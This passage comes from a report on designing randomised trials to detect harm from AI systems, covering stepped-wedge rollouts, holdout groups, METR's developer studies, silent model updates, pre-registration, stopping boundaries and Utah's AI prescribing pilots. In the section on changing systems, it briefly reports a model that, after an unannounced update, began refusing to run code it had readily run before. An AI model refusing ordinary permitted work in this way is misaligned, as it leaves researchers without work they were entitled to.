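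Harm to patients was much harder to detect. A scribe might record the wrong dose, and another doctor might rely on it months later. The team rated a random sample of 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 for accuracy, but the presentation doesn't include a comparable rating for notes written without AI. If a dangerous error occurred once in 10,000 notes, the trial's 71,000 or so notes would contain about seven, and the sample would probably contain at most one. The researchers also invited 856 patients to interviews, and 20 took part. They mostly felt that their clinician listened more closely, but few patients could spot a wrong dose in a note.

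### Harms that a stepped wedge can miss

From week 13, all the Wisconsin clinicians had access to the scribe, so the second half of the trial had no comparison group. Every stepped-wedge trial that runs to the end of its schedule has this problem. A harm that takes a year to develop would appear only after the comparison group was gone.

A harm that grows slowly can even look like a benefit. Suppose the same four branches have no training programme, so their error rates would stay constant without the assistant. The assistant has no effect in a branch's first two periods of use, then adds 1 percentage point to the error rate in the third and 2 points in the fourth, as clerks forget the rules. Only branch A has more errors in period 4, and only A and B do in period 5.

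If analysts fit the standard model to these figures, with a fixed level for each branch, the estimated effect is

θ₁ + 0.3θ₂ − 0.1θ₃ − 0.2θ₄

where θ₁ is the effect in a branch's first period of use, θ₂ the effect in its second, and so on. With effects of 0, 0, 1 and 2 points, the estimate is −0.5. The model reports that the assistant *prevents* errors. It allows for only one constant treatment effect, so it blames part of the late rise on the period and expects branches C and D to get worse as well. When they don't, it credits the assistant that they have just received.

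Analysts can let the effect vary with time. Afshar and Baumann did this and found little variation over 24 weeks. But in the example, only branch A reaches a fourth period of use, so any estimate of the later harm depends on that one branch. A supplier's update to the model can cause similar confusion if it coincides with a step.

Using this schedule also means assuming that everyone will adopt the system. UW Health would have bought the licences with or without the trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, consider the design particularly suitable when people expect the intervention to do more good than harm. If an organisation seriously suspects harm, a schedule that gives the system to more people every few weeks is a poor choice, especially if each step starts before anyone has analysed the last one.

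In a doctoral thesis on these trials, Thompson (2018) found that it is more efficient to end before the last clusters switch. In the table, every branch has the assistant in period 5, so that period adds no within-period comparison. Ending after period 4 would save the office the work of period 5 and allow branch D to be observed without the assistant for longer.

### Keeping a comparison group

In a parallel cluster trial, some clusters get the system at the start and the others go without it until the end. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) used this design to test CONCERN, which warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. Nurses often notice subtle changes before a patient's vital signs are alarming, and they then check the patient more often. CONCERN looks for such patterns in the nurses' records and gives each patient a green, yellow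 or red score every hour.

The trial covered 74 hospital units in two health systems and 60,893 stays over a year. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the other units, a difference of four deaths per 1,000 stays. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays and less sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

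Patients monitored by CONCERN were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed unexpected transfers among the bad outcomes the system should reduce. If the trial had counted only transfers, CONCERN would have looked harmful. Because the death rate was also lower, the increase more likely means that staff acted sooner.

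The first hospitals started using CONCERN in 2020 and the others in 2021, when the pandemic was changing which patients came to hospital and how many died. Units with and without the system went through the same months, so the pandemic affected both groups.

The design did not prevent all interference. Many patients moved between units during their stay, and some will have spent time both with and without CONCERN. Rossetti had planned to analyse some results by unit, but had to do so by patient instead. If patients in the comparison group got some of the benefit, the true effect could be larger than the trial found. Randomising whole hospitals would have reduced this mixing but left far fewer clusters.

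When a parallel trial ends with good results, the comparison group usually gets the system soon afterwards. To detect harms that take longer to appear, an organisation can keep a holdout group, a small random share of clusters that goes without the system for at least a year after everyone else gets it. In the Chinese study of secondary-school students, the full loss in exam results took about two years to appear. A holdout group of schools could have shown whether AI was causing the loss, as long as their students did not use AI.

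A small holdout group makes the comparison less precise. If it contains 10% of the cases, the trial needs roughly 2.8 times as many cases in total to match the precision of two equal groups. This hardly matters for a company with millions of users, but an organisation with 20 branches would have only two in its holdout group, too few to distinguish the system's effect from whatever else is unusual about those two branches.

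Holding a system back can do harm. After a result like Rossetti's, few hospitals could justify leaving patients without the warnings for another year. A holdout group makes more sense for an office assistant that saves some time and might slowly weaken its users' skills.

### Drawing lots for a rollout that will happen anyway

Companies often release products in stages because they can't supply or train everybody at once. Since some people have to wait anyway, choosing who goes first by lottery costs little more than choosing any other way. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called staged release an underused opportunity and said that using it is "not that expensive".

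The organisation lists the teams or sites that are ready for the system, draws their order at random and records the dates. It then collects the same outcomes from everyone, including those still waiting. Managers must not swap places in the queue. If some do, or if a site gets the system late, analysts should still compare the sites by their order in the draw, since the sites that push forward may be the keenest or the best run. Most of the extra cost comes from measuring outcomes at sites that don't have the system yet.

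After the trial, UW Health expanded its scribe from 66 clinicians to about 800. An expansion of that size, carried out in random order, could test for harms that 66 clinicians were too few to reveal. The American hospital group RWJBarnabas Health had a similar opportunity with another system that warns of deteriorating patients. It first monitored the system's performance, then rapidly introduced it at ten more hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% afterwards. The warnings may well have caused the fall, but Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, had already cautioned that most studies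 of electronic warning systems were before-and-after comparisons. If RWJBarnabas had introduced the system in random order, with a few months between hospitals, it could have separated the effect of the warnings from that of other changes.

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* ranks a randomised rollout above most unrandomised evaluations, but an unrandomised rollout can still be informative if the order has little to do with the outcomes. For example, a company might start where its servers have spare capacity, or go from north to south. Analysts can then compare how much the early and late sites changed. If errors fall from 6% to 5% at sites with the system, and from 5% to 4.5% at sites still waiting, the system seems to have cut the error rate by half a percentage point. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which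 is more believable if their error rates had moved in parallel for years beforehand.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) used a staggered rollout in this way. It compared patients whose condition set off an alert at hospitals that had the warning system to patients at hospitals the rollout had not yet reached. The primary outcome was death within 30 days of the alert, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the system.

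The comparison is unreliable when managers choose the first sites because of their results. Branches that have just had their worst quarter will probably make fewer errors afterwards even if the assistant is useless, and clerks at the best-run branches may catch mistakes that would get through elsewhere. Small harms are also hard to detect with this comparison, because a half-point difference between the trends at early and late sites would be enough to hide them or be mistaken for them.

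## What if the system changes, or nobody will work without it?

Waiting lists and holdout groups work only if people agree to do without the system for a while and the system stays roughly the same until the trial ends. With AI, both conditions can fail within months. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, began two similar experiments with software developers, one in February 2025 and one in August. The first gave a clear and surprising result, but METR considers the second result unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

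### Developers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

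| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more (confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

The developers defined each task before the draw, so they could not look more productive with AI just by splitting the same work into more pieces. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. The developers' forecasts helped to correct for this, and without the adjustment the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

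The developers reported their own times, but they only had to say how long a task had taken, not estimate how long it would have taken without AI. The researchers could check these reports against screen recordings. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They knew their large, old projects very well, so Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to beginners or new projects.

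### What contamination does to the numbers

The recordings also showed how closely the developers had followed the random assignment. In 54 recordings, the researchers found three cases of forbidden AI use. Developers did not use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

Let a be the share of cases in the AI group where people use AI, and c the share in the comparison group. If using AI changes the outcome by d on average, the difference between the groups is about

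(a − c) × d

Here a is about 0.84 and c about 0.06, so the trial would measure 78% of the effect of actual use. The 19% slowdown from having access to AI would then mean a slowdown of roughly 25% from using it.

The sample size a trial needs rises steeply as contamination increases. In the grants office, the assistant raises wrong refusals from 5 to 10 per 1,000 applications, and the trial needs about 4,700 applications in each group. If clerks break the rules and use a similar AI tool for 30% of the comparison cases, the rate there rises to 6.5 per 1,000, and the trial needs about 10,500 in each group. If they use it for half, the trial needs about 21,800. An office that kept its original sample size would probably miss the harm.

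A strict ban on AI isn't always the right comparison. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so any effect is relative to the tools people already have. If clerks already paste half their cases into public chatbots, the office is choosing between those chatbots and its own assistant. A trial that lets the comparison group carry on as usual compares those two options, but it doesn't show whether the office would be better off with no AI at all.

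### The experiment that developers avoided

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the later experiment, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

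Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, so METR lost many of the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers. Its interviews suggest that higher expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but both changed at once, so METR can't say exactly how much each contributed.

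Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and six hours on each of the other four, cutting the total from 100 hours to 70. If the developer withholds those four, the trial will show a saving of 10% instead of 30%. The comparison is still fair, but only for the tasks entered in the draw.

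Developers also left unfinished some of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of theirs. This is a separate problem because it makes the groups unequal after the draw. Suppose AI has no effect, and each group has five two-hour tasks and five ten-hour tasks. If developers without AI abandon two of the long tasks, the average time for their finished tasks falls from six hours to five, and AI seems to make tasks take 20% longer. A trial should therefore report unfinished tasks as a separate outcome.

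Finally, some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. A developer might spend ten minutes giving an agent instructions and then do other work while it runs for 50 minutes, so the task takes an hour by the clock but only ten minutes of the developer's attention.

METR's belief in a larger speed-up rests partly on what developers told it, and its earlier experiment had shown that developers are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support from the data. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is only weak evidence, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly for the larger difference it gave and did not calculate the uncertainty. A rough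 adjustment for the missing people and tasks, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, gave a speed-up of 20%.

The missing data matter even more for a trial that looks for harm. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the early experiment recalls not wanting to risk having to work without AI on tasks that felt important or daunting. Unnoticed mistakes may do the most damage in those tasks. The people who refuse to work without AI may also have lost the most skill. A similar trial could therefore underestimate the harm, even if METR is right that its experiment also underestimates the gain in speed.

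### Getting a comparison group back

METR is considering several other designs. Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive experiment could persuade more people to follow the rules. If everyone works on the same fixed task, nobody can withhold the tasks that suit AI best, but the task may not resemble their normal work. Randomising developers instead of tasks also prevents this selection, but some developers would have to do everything without AI, so more of them may refuse. The trial would also need more participants for the same statistical power.

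Getting people to work without AI will probably become more expensive. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because answers varied widely and it had only rough estimates of people's pay. But METR also notes that working without AI may take increasingly more effort than working with it, which would make randomised trials more expensive.

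Researchers can avoid asking anyone to stop using AI by comparing organisations that adopted it at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms this way. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but their colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. METR's experiments would have missed this extra work because they measured the time of the developer doing the task. However, the firms chose when to adopt AI, so, as in any unrandomised rollout, other differences between early and late adopters could partly explain the results.

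### When the system changes during the trial

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks for eight weeks with either AI or only the internet. One of the researchers, writing for METR, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. During the eight weeks, companies released four new frontier models (those among the most capable of their time), so a trial of this kind is unlikely to finish before its models are out of date.

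The model inside a trial can also change without warning. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a study when a model that had readily run code began to refuse more often. The provider had updated the model without changing its name, and the researcher could no longer get the earlier version.

If an update reaches everyone in the AI group, the comparison can remain fair, but the trial now measures the old and new versions combined. Suppose clerks without the assistant wrongly refuse 5 grants per 1,000 applications. With the assistant, the rate is 2 for the first three months and 8 for the three months after an update. Both groups average 5 over the six months, so the trial shows no harm, and the office keeps an assistant that now causes 60% more wrong refusals than clerks working without it.

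The office can record the version used for every case and compare the groups before and after each update. It may not learn about silent updates, so it should also put the same 100 old applications through the assistant every week and look for changes in the drafts. AI answers vary even when the system hasn't changed, so the office first needs to measure how much they normally differ between runs.

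### Five ways to deal with new versions

| Approach | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one version for the whole trial (version pinning) | What does this version do? | Participants miss improvements, and the result may describe a model that nobody uses any more |
| Guarantee access to old versions afterwards | Does the result hold up when someone repeats the trial? | The provider has to keep old models running and secure |
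| Test the service with all its updates | What happens to organisations that subscribe to this service? | The trial may not show which version caused a harm |
| Randomise people between the old and new versions | Does the upgrade make things better or worse? | Harm that both versions cause stays hidden |
| Run a standing trial and add new models as they appear | How do the effects change over time? | A permanent team and a steady supply of participants |

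Version pinning has to cover the model's instructions, its safety filters and the software that connects it to its tools, as well as the model itself, because all of these can affect the result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested how much that software matters by running Claude Opus 5 on 45 programming tasks with two releases of Claude Code, one a year older than the other. The two releases passed about the same number of tasks, but their results differed on an average of 4 tasks, compared with 2 between two runs of the newer release. The total can therefore stay the same while the failures move to other tasks, which matters if some failures are much more serious than others. If the trial reveals a dangerous fault, however, the team has to fix it or stop using the system, even though this ends the pinned comparison.

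Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and give researchers secure access to them. A second team could then also check whether an old version had a fault that people discovered only later. But a provider can't promise access under all circumstances. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Any trial of it running then would have lost access, even if the contract guaranteed it.

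Testing the whole service makes the most sense for an organisation that will buy a subscription and accept its updates as they come. The result needs dates because it describes the service during the trial and may not hold after the next update.

A trial that compares old and new versions of an AI system doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Paskov and colleagues note that people can usually tell whether they have an AI system, so their expectations may affect the results. Comparing versions makes blinding possible, because people may not be able to tell which version they have if both look the same on screen.

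METR recently tried this design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot for larger ones, covered only one task, and did not show whether people do better with either model than without AI.

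The choice of outcome matters just as much when both groups use AI. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 to compare it with the older models its users had to go back to. The main comparison followed 297 of these users and 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. With Fable 5 available, the share of proposed code changes that entered a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

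However, about 93% of the users' changes had already been accepted before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers approved 95% themselves. Someone who overlooks a bug will accept it whichever model wrote it, so the acceptance rate could hardly have shown whether the newer model's code was better or more dangerous, and it does not justify the paper's title.

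Differences between versions may also be small and therefore hard to detect. If an upgrade raises wrong refusals from 10 to 12 per 1,000, the office needs about 42,700 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Small increases also add up. Suppose every upgrade raises wrong refusals by 10%, which the office accepts because its non-inferiority margin is 20%. After five upgrades, the rate will have risen from 5 per 1,000 to about 8, even though each version passed its test. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees calls this kind of gradual change a "boiling frog" problem. To notice it, the office must keep comparing new versions with a fixed reference, such as the original version or a small group of cases decided without AI.

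A standing trial can include such a reference. It resembles a platform trial in medicine, where new treatments join while the trial is running and share a comparison group. With 100 people per group, testing three models in separate trials takes 600 people, but only 400 if the models share one comparison group. The Active Site researcher proposes a large trial about twice a year, or even a continuous one when the need for evidence is constant. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model is fairly easy once the participants are there. Still, two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million.

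Analysts should compare results for each new model only with results from people who joined during the same months. The interviewee who described the "boiling frog" problem also warned that repeating a study six months later can give different results simply because people have become more familiar with AI. For the same reason, a standing trial of novices has to keep recruiting new ones.

### When is a result too old?

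The participant in METR's early experiment thought it would be a mistake to still cite its result three months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. But those tasks are mostly in software, and their growth in length does not show how quickly the rate of wrongly refused grants changes, so a fixed expiry date for every trial would make little sense.

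A better test is whether the conditions that produced the result have changed. The 19% slowdown depended on tools whose suggestions developers mostly rejected, and by early 2026 METR thought it likely that AI sped developers up more than it had a year earlier. The same experiment also found that people misjudge their own speed, which has more to do with people than with a particular model. METR still treated that finding as a reason for caution in its 2026 survey. Likewise, a loss of skill among clerks could outlast several versions of the assistant, while an update might remove a specific error overnight.

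A finding that a system is safe should generally expire sooner than a finding that it causes harm. A new version can introduce faults, so a clean result for the old version offers limited reassurance. If the old version caused harm, it is safer to assume that the new one does too until someone has tested it. Waiting for a test will sometimes delay a useful improvement, but the test can be quick when the harm comes from the model's own errors. The office can run the new version on the cases from the old trial and have reviewers compare the drafts without knowing which version wrote them. If the serious errors differ between the two versions by more than they differ between repeat runs of the same version, the office needs a new trial. It also needs one if the clerks or their way of working have changed, because rerunning old cases doesn't test how people respond to the drafts.

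An organisation can also rely on an ageing result for longer if it can reverse its decision. The Active Site researcher recommends relying on quicker tests between large trials only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release and the possible harm in the meantime is tolerable. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back, so it needs up-to-date evidence before release.

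## What should be fixed in advance, and when should a trial stop?

Even with fair randomisation and a good measure of harm, a trial team still has to decide, once the data arrive, which outcome to report first, which cases to leave out, when to end the trial and whether to publish it. People who have seen the results and hope the system works can hide harm through any of these decisions, often without meaning to and without reporting a false number.

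### Choices made after seeing the results

Suppose beginners decide a fifth of the applications in the grants office. The assistant lowers the error rate of experienced clerks from 5% to 4% but raises that of beginners from 5% to 9%, so the overall rate stays at 5%. If the analysts then exclude the beginners as "still in training", the assistant appears to cut errors by a fifth.

Switching outcomes can hide harm just as well. The office may have chosen wrong refusals as its trial's main outcome. If these rise, but not by a statistically significant amount, and clerks also work faster, the office can open its report with the time saved and put the refusals in an appendix.

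Stopping a trial early because the results look good exaggerates the benefit. Suppose the assistant really lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%. With 1,000 applications in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.8 percentage points. A team that stops at this point because the benefit is significant will therefore report at least 1.8 times the true benefit. It also stops looking for harms that are rare or slow to develop.

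Finally, organisations can leave disappointing trials unpublished. If 40 offices test an assistant that makes no difference, about one of them will find a statistically significant benefit by chance. If only that office publishes, readers will see one successful trial and none of the other 39.

Even analysts with nothing to gain get different answers from the same data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large social and behavioural science project in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to its numerical estimate.

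Pre-registration limits a team's freedom to fit its analysis to the results, because the team publishes its hypotheses, outcomes and analysis plan, with a date, before anyone sees the data. Wilder and Zhou note that many journals require this for field experiments, while AI conferences do not. They want conferences to make authors declare whether they pre-registered. They accept unplanned analyses, which can produce valuable findings, as long as the paper labels them as unplanned and reviewers treat them with more suspicion.

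A public register also shows which trials began and never reported. But registration protects nobody unless someone compares the final report with the plan.

### What to register for an AI system

A protocol for a drug trial can name the drug and the dose. An AI system needs a longer description, because its behaviour depends on its settings and on what people let it do. The grants office might register the following:

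| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, instructions, filters and connecting software |
| Permissions | The assistant can read an application and draft a letter, but cannot send it or change records |
| Update policy | Only urgent security fixes, each with a date. Any other change starts a new count of cases |
| Harm categories | Wrong refusals, wrong payments, leaks, long delays, loss of clerks' skill, and serious events nobody foresaw |
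| Margin | At most 2.5 extra wrong refusals per 1,000 applications |
| Analysis | All randomised applications, with beginners' cases also analysed separately |
| Decision | Adopt the assistant if the whole confidence interval is below the margin. Withdraw it if the interval lies above zero and reaches the margin. Otherwise, no wider use without more data |

Offices are probably most tempted to leave out the last row, because it commits managers to a decision they may not like. Without that row, managers can respond to a bad result by calling the trial a learning exercise.

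The trial also needs enough cases to test the chosen margin. Suppose clerks without the assistant wrongly refuse 5 grants per 1,000 applications, and clerks with it do no worse. The office would need about 12,500 applications in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the assistant adds fewer than 2.5 wrongful refusals per 1,000. For a margin of 1 per 1,000, it would need about 78,000 in each group. An office that can't recruit enough cases should say so in the protocol and look for partners, rather than widen the margin to fit the cases it has.

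### Checklists, and whether trials report harm

Medicine has standard checklists for what a trial's protocol (SPIRIT) and final report (CONSORT) should contain. Both gained an extension for AI in 2020. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a protocol that follows SPIRIT-AI should describe the system's intended use, its input data, how people interact with it and how the team will handle updates. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on similar matters, such as the version of the algorithm. The report should also analyze the system's errors or explain why it doesn't.

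The option to explain is a loophole, because a trial that never looked for errors can satisfy the CONSORT-AI item by giving a reason. In 2022, Plana, Shung and colleagues reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care and found that 38 had not analysed the system's errors. Many of these trials began before CONSORT-AI existed, so newer ones may do better. Some of the 38 may still have reported injuries to patients, but without an analysis of the AI's mistakes, readers would learn little about how the system fails.

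*Principles and Guidelines* objects that both checklists assume a medical setting and a system that stays the same. It proposes 33 guidelines for trials of AI in any field, though nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. The guideline on harms tells researchers to:

- name the categories of harm in advance, including loss of skill, over-reliance, disrupted work and psychological effects
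- look for harms in both groups with identical methods
- report how frequent, severe and long-lasting they are in each group, even when the difference is not statistically significant
- discuss them with the main results instead of in supplementary material
- watch whether more people drop out of one group, which may itself be a sign of harm.

This list is good for identifying harm to users but less useful for identifying harm to the people their work affects, because the guidelines concentrate on how AI affects users' performance. The grants office would have to extend it to cover harm to applicants.

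Another guideline calls for a single primary outcome that represents success. A trial sized to measure speed will probably be too small to measure wrong refusals. The guidelines also allow a composite outcome with justified weights, but this can hide a rare harm too. Where serious harm is plausible, the office should make the trial large enough to measure that harm, which will usually provide more than enough cases to measure speed.

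### A stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies set precedents and researchers in a young field have a lot of freedom in their analysis.

The stricter threshold reduces false findings of benefit. Suppose companies test 100 AI tools, of which 10 work and 90 do nothing, in trials with 80% power at the usual threshold. About 8 of the useful tools will show a significant benefit, and so will about 2 of the useless ones, so roughly one in five of the apparent benefits is false. At a threshold of 0.005, trials of the same size would detect 5 of the useful tools, and only about one in 23 of the apparent benefits would be false.

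When the effect is a harm, the same rule protects the tool instead of the public. Suppose the assistant doubles wrong refusals from 5 to 10 per 1,000 applications:

| Applications in each group | Chance of detecting the harm at p < 0.05 | At p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 7% |
| 4,700 | 80% | 50% |
| 7,900 | 96% | 80% |

The guidelines soften this by treating a p-value as a matter of degree rather than as pass or fail, and by accepting a less strict threshold for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. If each application counts as a person, the less strict threshold would apply to the two larger trials in the table but not to the smallest, which already has the least chance of detecting the harm.

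Claims of benefit should require strong evidence, and claims of safety a non-inferiority test. Much less evidence of harm should be enough to trigger a closer look.

### Looking at the data before the end

If an assistant is wrongly refusing grants, the office should not wait two years to find out. But checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the assistant makes no difference, and the analysts test for a difference each time another fifth of the applications has arrived. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all five is about 14%. This is less than the sum of the five risks because each test includes the data from the earlier ones. With 20 tests, the chance is about 25%.

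A sequential boundary corrects this by making the individual tests stricter, so that the risk of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. Pocock's boundary sets the same threshold for every test. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is extremely strict at first and ends close to the ordinary 0.05. For five evenly spaced tests, the p-value has to fall below these thresholds:

| Test | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
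|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Risk of a false alarm over the whole trial | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits claims of benefit because it makes stopping early on a lucky start nearly impossible, but it can be much too slow to stop a trial for harm. In the trial with 4,700 applications in each group, if the assistant doubles wrong refusals, this boundary gives only about a 7% chance of stopping by the second test. The chance rises to about 47% if the office instead pauses whenever wrong refusals are more common with the assistant at p < 0.05. Stopping at the second test would spare about 14 applicants a wrong refusal.

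In return, the office accepts about a 7% chance of pausing the trial at some point even if the assistant is harmless. This seems reasonable because a needless pause delays the trial by a few weeks, while a false claim of benefit may lead the office to give the assistant to every clerk and end the comparison that could have exposed the mistake.

Stronger evidence may be needed when pausing a trial is dangerous. If a hospital switches off a system that warns nurses about deteriorating patients, and the system was working properly, patients could die. The hospital might therefore want stronger evidence of a fault than the grants office would. Some events should stop a trial without any statistical test. If the assistant sends one applicant's bank details to another, the office should stop using it until someone knows why that happened.

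*Principles and Guidelines* also calls for stopping rules, but the ones it describes address problems with data quality, such as duplicate participants, suspiciously fast answers or uneven dropout. A team that adopted only these might have no rule for stopping a trial that was hurting people.

### Who gets to look

If the managers who bought the assistant see early results, they may explain away a bad sign, and clerks who see them may change how they work. In large medical trials, early results therefore often go to a safety monitoring board, a small committee with no stake in the result that normally includes a statistician and experts in the subject. A Kenyan trial of a medical language model also had one.

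The board agrees on its rules before the trial starts. It then receives data on the harms in each group at set intervals, while the trial team sees only the combined figures. The board can recommend that the trial continue, change, pause or stop, but the organisation running the trial usually makes the final decision.

A board can consider evidence that a formula leaves out. Its members can read individual cases, notice that three odd errors have the same cause, and take account of news from elsewhere, such as another office reporting the same fault. They may also decide to continue after the results cross a boundary, for example if a backlog of difficult cases explains the difference. They should record their reasons, because the board offers no protection if it can always find a reason to continue.

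### Utah's acne pilot

In autumn 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second, the system prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and a physician reviews the cases every day. In the third, physicians check a sample once a week.

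This is a sensible way to limit damage. The system can choose only from approved treatments, does not prescribe pills, and does not handle severe cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also gives the plan some of the force of a registered protocol, because the company must follow the safety protocol in its proposal and every signatory must approve changes in writing.

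The stages, however, provide limited evidence of safety. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 cases with no errors, it could still be about 0.6%, or 6 patients in every 1,000. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes the stages in prescriptions instead of patients. The difference matters because five prescriptions for one person tell us less than one prescription for each of five people.

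These limits hold only if the reviewers notice every error. If they notice half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. A reviewer who sees only the patient's photographs and answers cannot know that the patient forgot to mention an allergy, and no one can tell on the day of the prescription whether the cream will burn the patient's skin. To find such problems, someone would have to contact a random sample of patients a few weeks later.

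A trial is unlikely to produce a completely clean record. Nolla Health told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about 4 of the first 100 prescriptions and 20 of the first 500. Some of these disagreements will be matters of preference, and others may be dangerous mistakes. The protocol therefore has to define what counts as an error before the first patient arrives, or reviewers may be tempted to classify each awkward case as a matter of preference.

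A stage can end after a set number of patients, but the protocol also needs a result that would prevent the next stage from starting. For example, the trial could pause if reviewers find four or more serious errors in 500 cases. If the true rate of serious errors is 1 in 500, this rule would cause a needless pause about 2% of the time. If the rate is 1 in 100, it would trigger a pause nearly three times in four, assuming the reviewers notice the errors.

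A new fault is hardest to detect in the last stage. Suppose an update makes 1% of prescriptions wrong, and physicians check 20 a week. They would have about an 18% chance each week of seeing even one error.

The three stages also lack a comparison group. Doctors make mistakes when they prescribe acne treatments, and some patients would get no treatment without the AI. If Nolla Health randomly assigned some of its patients to an online doctor, the pilot could show whether the AI's patients did better or worse than the doctor's.

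### The earlier pilot of prescription renewals

Since January 2026, another company, Doctronic, has been using AI in Utah to renew prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote. It covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication, so a mistake could be more serious than one involving acne cream. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case.

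The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the others, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician thought the renewal was appropriate.

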